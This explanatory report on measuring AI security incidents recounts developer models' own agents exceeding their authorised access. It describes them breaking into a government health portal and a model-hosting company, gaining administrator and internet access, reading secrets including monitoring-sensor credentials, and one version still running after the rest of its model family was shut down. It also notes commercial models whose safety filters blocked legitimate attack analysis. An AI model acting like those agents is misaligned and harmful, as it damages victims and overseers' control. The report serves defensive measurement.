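Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline for the Medicare portal, based on documents tabled in the Australian parliament. OpenAI's agent got into the portal early on 19 June, Australian time. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, 54 days later, after a review covering billions of training and test runs. OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, 29 days after that. The email went to an address for tip-offs from the public, and the agency's security team found it in a daily check almost 36 hours later.

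The agency's dwell time was therefore 84 days, if detection means that somebody read the email. OpenAI knew about the incident for about a third of that time. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised the delay and said investigators would examine why the government's own systems had missed the breach. OpenAI conceded in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) that it should have responded better.

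In its email of 10 September, OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials. But its later statement, as reported in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), lists credentials among the things the model retrieved. A company that measures how fast it notifies victims should also record when it last had to correct what it told them.

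When the intruder is the developer's own model, the developer has records of what the attacker did. With these, the developer can date the start to the minute, as with a red team, and can find an intrusion months after it ended. But it has to search the records, and both companies did so only after the Hugging Face attack.

### Eight times for one attack

Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, detected the attack on itself fairly quickly. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on Thursday 16 July, says the company had detected the intrusion "earlier this week" and that it had spread over a weekend. OpenAI's technical report on the incident dates the first break-in to Saturday 11 July, so the dwell time was between two and five days. Hugging Face has since improved its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week,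 which suggests that the weekend had slowed it down.

OpenAI took longer to realise that the attackers were its own agents. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the incident had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later an alert went off on OpenAI's network, and on 20 July the two companies found that they were looking at the same stolen credentials. In its announcement the next day, OpenAI (2026) credited its security team with discovering the activity. The Record noted that the company did not say how long the agent had access before it was detected. Most of the dates were first published in the technical report in late August, and at least eight different figures can be calculated from them.

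| From | To | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May: agents get internet access they shouldn't have | About the same day: an internal team notices | Almost none |
| 26 June: agents gain administrator access to a shared server | 27 June: first alert | Under 28 hours |
| 26 June: the same | 5 July: staff open a security incident | 9 days |
| 8 July: agents reach the internet again | 19 July: alert | 11 days |
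| 11 July: break-in at Hugging Face | 20 July: OpenAI makes the connection | 9 days |
| 19 July: alert | 20 July: first containment measures | 1 day |
| 19 July: alert | 23 July: staff report the model family shut down | 4 days |
| 19 July: alert | 29 July: staff shut down one more version they had missed | 10 days |

OpenAI could have reported any of the first five as its time to detect. The alert of 27 June would have looked best on a dashboard, because the software reacted within about a day and responders investigated. They traced the activity to a test, and the on-call staff advised that it did not need to be stopped. The agents kept their access for another eight days. The headline of Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) refers to these earlier signals.

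The May observation has a similar problem. One team saw something wrong almost at once, but in early July the leaders responsible for incident response still didn't understand how the agents were communicating or why it mattered. A better definition for an AI developer would stop the clock when someone with the authority to halt the model recognises the problem.

Containment needs a stricter end point too. For an intruder that is itself a model, it should mean that every copy has stopped. On 5 July OpenAI took the compromised server offline, which would have counted as a response within hours of that day's alert. It brought a rebuilt server online early the next morning, and less than 47 hours later the agents had found another way to the internet. After the alert of 19 July, staff reported the whole model family shut down within four days, but on 29 July they had to shut down one more version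 they had missed.

OpenAI has since set two time goals. When its monitors, which read the models' reasoning and actions, find something worrying, a notification should follow within 30 minutes. Paged staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't confirm within 30 minutes that the warning is false. If that rule had covered the alert of 27 June, the test should have stopped, because responders had confirmed that the activity was real.

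Both goals count time only after a monitor has noticed something. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the Hugging Face break-in, about nine days earlier than the alert that led to the discovery. But the company tested the monitoring on an attack it had already studied, which makes a good result more likely. Testing with planted attacks that the monitors' designers don't know about would give better evidence.

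### Seven indicators

An AI developer can build more useful indicators from the same records if it adds some that don't depend on having detected an attacker. The thresholds below are starting points based on figures in earlier sections, not industry standards.

| Indicator | Formula | Data source | Raise an alarm if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long dwell times | 90th percentile of dwell time, separately for criminals, states, insiders and the company's own models | Case files | Any case lasted longer than it takes to copy the weights out |
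| Found by outsiders | Intrusions that outsiders reported first, divided by all detected intrusions, over 12 months | Case files | One such case involved systems that touch weights |
| Telemetry coverage | Systems touching weights that sent telemetry in the past day, divided by all systems touching weights | Sensor, network and permission records | Below 100% |
| Log reach | Shortest log retention on those systems, divided by the longest known dwell time | Log settings, public incident reports | Below 1 |
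| Red-team steps detected | Steps that staff recognised within an hour, divided by all steps the testers took | Testers' log, defenders' case log | Below half, or none before the testers reached the weights |
| Age of last search | Days since the last full search for old intrusions | Search records | Over 90 days |
| Containment in drills | Slowest time from alert to confirmed stop in the last four drills | Drill log | Longer than the copying time minus the usual time to detect |

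Reporting dwell times separately for each type of attacker keeps forty quickly detected criminal intrusions from masking one long intrusion by a spy. A high percentile adds little when there are few cases. By the usual ranking method, the 90th percentile of fewer than ten cases is the longest one, so a small developer might as well give its board the whole list. There will often be no cases to list for state intruders, and that row should read "none found" rather than "none". If investigators can establish only that an intruder was there for "at least 90 days", the developer should record it that way in the list.

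The share found by outsiders is just as unstable. If a developer has five intrusions a year, a single case reported by the police moves the share by 20 percentage points, so each case deserves attention on its own. As the model of missing cases showed, the share can't tell a developer how many intrusions everybody missed, but the cases it counts do show where the company's monitoring failed. *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic's Mythos AI* (Jungco, 2026) describes Anthropic investigating a report that outsiders had used its restricted model through a contractor's systems. A developer should also measure how long such reports wait to be read. At Services Australia, the wait was a day and a half.

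A telemetry coverage figure is accurate only if the list of systems behind it is complete. Suppose the monitoring software lists 200 systems that handle model weights, and 196 of them sent data yesterday, for coverage of 98%. If permission records show another 50 machines that can read the weights but send no data, the true figure is 78%. The list should come from records of who can access the weights, and include edge devices, hypervisors and the cloud provider's machines. Even with full coverage, the data may go unread, and an intruder may gain access to the sensors. Axios reports that OpenAI's agents were able to read 956 stored secrets, including sensor credentials for the company's monitoring tool.

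Log reach measures whether the company could reconstruct the longest documented intrusion. Volt Typhoon stayed with some victims for at least five years, and 90-day logs cover about a twentieth of that. Few companies will keep every log for five years, but a developer could keep detailed logs for somewhat more than a year and a compact record of logins and outgoing data volumes for five. The formula uses the shortest retention period because investigators lose the trail at the first system without records. An intruder can still delete logs, so copies belong on a separate system that the first system's administrators can't change. The longest known dwell time is a minimum, since other victims' logs were also too short.

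Red-team results should count every step, including those nobody noticed. If testers take 20 steps and staff detect eight, a median detection time of 15 minutes for those eight leaves out the other 12. Over all 20 steps there is no median, because more than half went undetected. The 40% detection rate is a rough estimate, compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 19% to 64% even if the steps were independent. Testers can also change the rate by choosing noisier steps, so the developer should repeat a fixed set each time and score new ones separately.

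The time since the last full search would have been the most useful measure in the cases above. If a search catches everything and intrusions start at random times, a search every 90 days finds them after 45 days on average and 90 at most. A monthly search at Anthropic could have found the April break-ins within about a month instead of 85 to 114 days, provided it looked for the right thing. Anthropic needed a day to search its 141,006 runs, while OpenAI's much larger review took until mid-August to find the Australian cases. An unscheduled search is also due whenever a competitor discloses a new kind of incident. The measure's weakness is that it depends on what counts as a "full" search, which the company has to define as a list of systems and records before it starts.

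A developer can base its threshold for containment time in drills on how long the weight file would take to copy. At 100 megabits per second, one terabyte takes 22 hours. If staff took ten hours to notice the last red-team test, they would have 12 hours left to stop the copying, and the threshold should be lower than that to leave a margin. Over an open one-gigabit connection, an attacker could copy 45% of the file even if the response took only two consecutive 30-minute steps like OpenAI's.

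Drills go better when everyone expects them, so at least one in four should be a surprise at a weekend. Drills should also include analysing the attack. When Hugging Face tried to do this with commercial AI models, the models' safety filters blocked the work because it involved real attack commands. The company switched to an open-weight model on its own machines and says it finished in hours what would usually take days. A developer that practised the analysis would find such a problem before a real attack. The testers should try again a week later to check that the shutdown has held, since one that lasts only two days doesn't count as containment.

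### A quarter in which the average improves

In this invented example, a developer found six intrusions between April and June, with dwell times of 1, 2, 4, 6, 12 and 95 days. It found the 95-day intrusion by searching old logs. Between July and September it found six more, with dwell times of 1, 1, 2, 3, 5 and 6 days. In August it moved its newest model to 50 new machines and connected only some of them to its monitoring. The engineers who were due to search the old logs spent the quarter setting up the new machines.

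| | April to June | July to September |
|---|---|---|
| Mean dwell time | 20 days | 3 days |
| Median dwell time | 5 days | 2.5 days |
| Telemetry coverage | 147 of 150 systems (98%) | 160 of 200 systems (80%) |
| Age of last search | 40 days | 132 days |

The mean fell by 17 days, and the single 95-day case accounts for 15 of them. Without it, the spring mean would have been five days. The company didn't search in the summer, so it couldn't have found another such intrusion the same way. The two indicators that got worse may therefore have produced most of the improvement in the average.

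The head of security and the engineer in charge of the unmonitored machines should hear about them on the day the figure drops, rather than at the end of the quarter. The machines should then either start sending telemetry or have the weights removed. Whoever decides whether to release the new model also needs to know, because the gap affects the file a thief would most want. The board's risk committee should get all four rows together, with a date by which coverage will be back at 100% and the search will be complete.

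The internal auditors, or somebody else other than the head of security, should prepare that report, since the head of security may be judged on the average. At OpenAI, the incident work goes through a group of senior safety staff and a committee of the foundation's board that oversees safety and security independently. A committee like that is a natural recipient of the report, but it can only ask about telemetry coverage if somebody gives it the figure.

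### How staff could game the figures

The simplest trick is to close trivial alerts quickly. Suppose a team handles 1,000 alerts a month, 990 of them harmless and ten serious.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Time to close a harmless alert | 12 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Time to close a serious alert | 5 hours | 15 hours |
| Mean over all alerts | 14.9 minutes | 13.0 minutes |

The mean improved and the median fell from 12 minutes to four, although serious alerts took three times as long. This can happen without dishonesty, because a team under pressure to lower its average will naturally start with the alerts it can close fastest. Reporting serious alerts separately removes the benefit of doing so, but it gives whoever grades the alerts a reason to mark serious ones as harmless. An auditor should therefore re-grade a random sample of the alerts marked harmless.

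A team can improve its figure by choosing a favorable start or end point, or by recording the start as "unknown" so that the case drops out of the average. A developer can guard against this by fixing the start and end points in writing before the year begins, publishing the number of cases without a start date, and having someone outside the team redate a few cases each year.

Staff can also avoid calling something an incident. On 27 June OpenAI's responders had a reason to treat what they saw as part of a test, and there is no sign that they were protecting a statistic. But the same decision would have been easier to make if a bonus had depended on the number of incidents. If staff recorded every alert they investigated and decided not to act on, with the reason and who made the decision, a reviewer could look at it again when something else happens.

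The indicators that don't depend on catching intruders can also be gamed. Coverage rises if the company removes unmonitored machines from the list instead of connecting them. Any search can count as full if nobody has specified what it must include. Testers who want to be invited back may choose steps the defenders can see. These indicators are still easier to check than a dwell time, because an auditor can pick a machine from the permission records and ask for yesterday's telemetry, but has no way to sample intrusions that nobody has found.

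If a developer lists cases found by searches separately from those found by alerts, the searchers get credit for finds like the 95-day case, and the everyday figure stays comparable between quarters.

### Legal reporting deadlines

Rules on frontier AI also set reporting deadlines, all of which run from when the developer learns of an incident. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, commits signatories to send a first report within five days of learning that their model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of weights, and within two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. California's SB 53, as signed in September 2025, gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" after discovering it, or 24 hours if they discover an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, as the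 legislature passed it in June 2025, gave them 72 hours from learning of an incident or of facts that make one reasonably likely.

It is doubtful whether the access to the Medicare portal would have been reportable under any of these rules, but its dates show how time is counted under them. OpenAI had recorded the incident by 12 August.

| Deadline | Latest date if the clock starts on 12 August |
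|---|---|
| 72 hours | 15 August |
| 5 days | 17 August |
| 15 days | 27 August |
| OpenAI's actual notice | 10 September |

OpenAI would have missed all three deadlines, but none of them counts the 54 days between the break-in and 12 August. If the company had begun its review six months later, each deadline would have fallen six months later too, and a report within three days of that discovery would have met them all. Because the deadlines run from discovery, a developer that never finds an intrusion cannot miss them.

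California's definition covers unauthorised access to model weights, or their theft, only if death or bodily injury results. A spy who copied the weights and kept them on a government server would not trigger that clause, even if the developer caught him the same day. The EU Code's five-day deadline applies to the theft of weights whether or not anyone is hurt, so it is more useful for this risk.

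A deadline that starts when a company knows of an incident also gives the company a reason to delay deciding that it knows. OpenAI had an alert on 19 July and evidence of a link to Hugging Face on 20 July, a difference of only a day. In the Australian case, the public record shows that the company had documented the incident "by" 12 August, but not how much earlier an employee first saw it. A developer can make such delays measurable by recording three dates for each incident: when it began, when an employee first suspected it, and when the company told the victim. For the Medicare portal, the first and last dates are 83 days apart, but a regulator who checked only the legal deadline would count 29 days.
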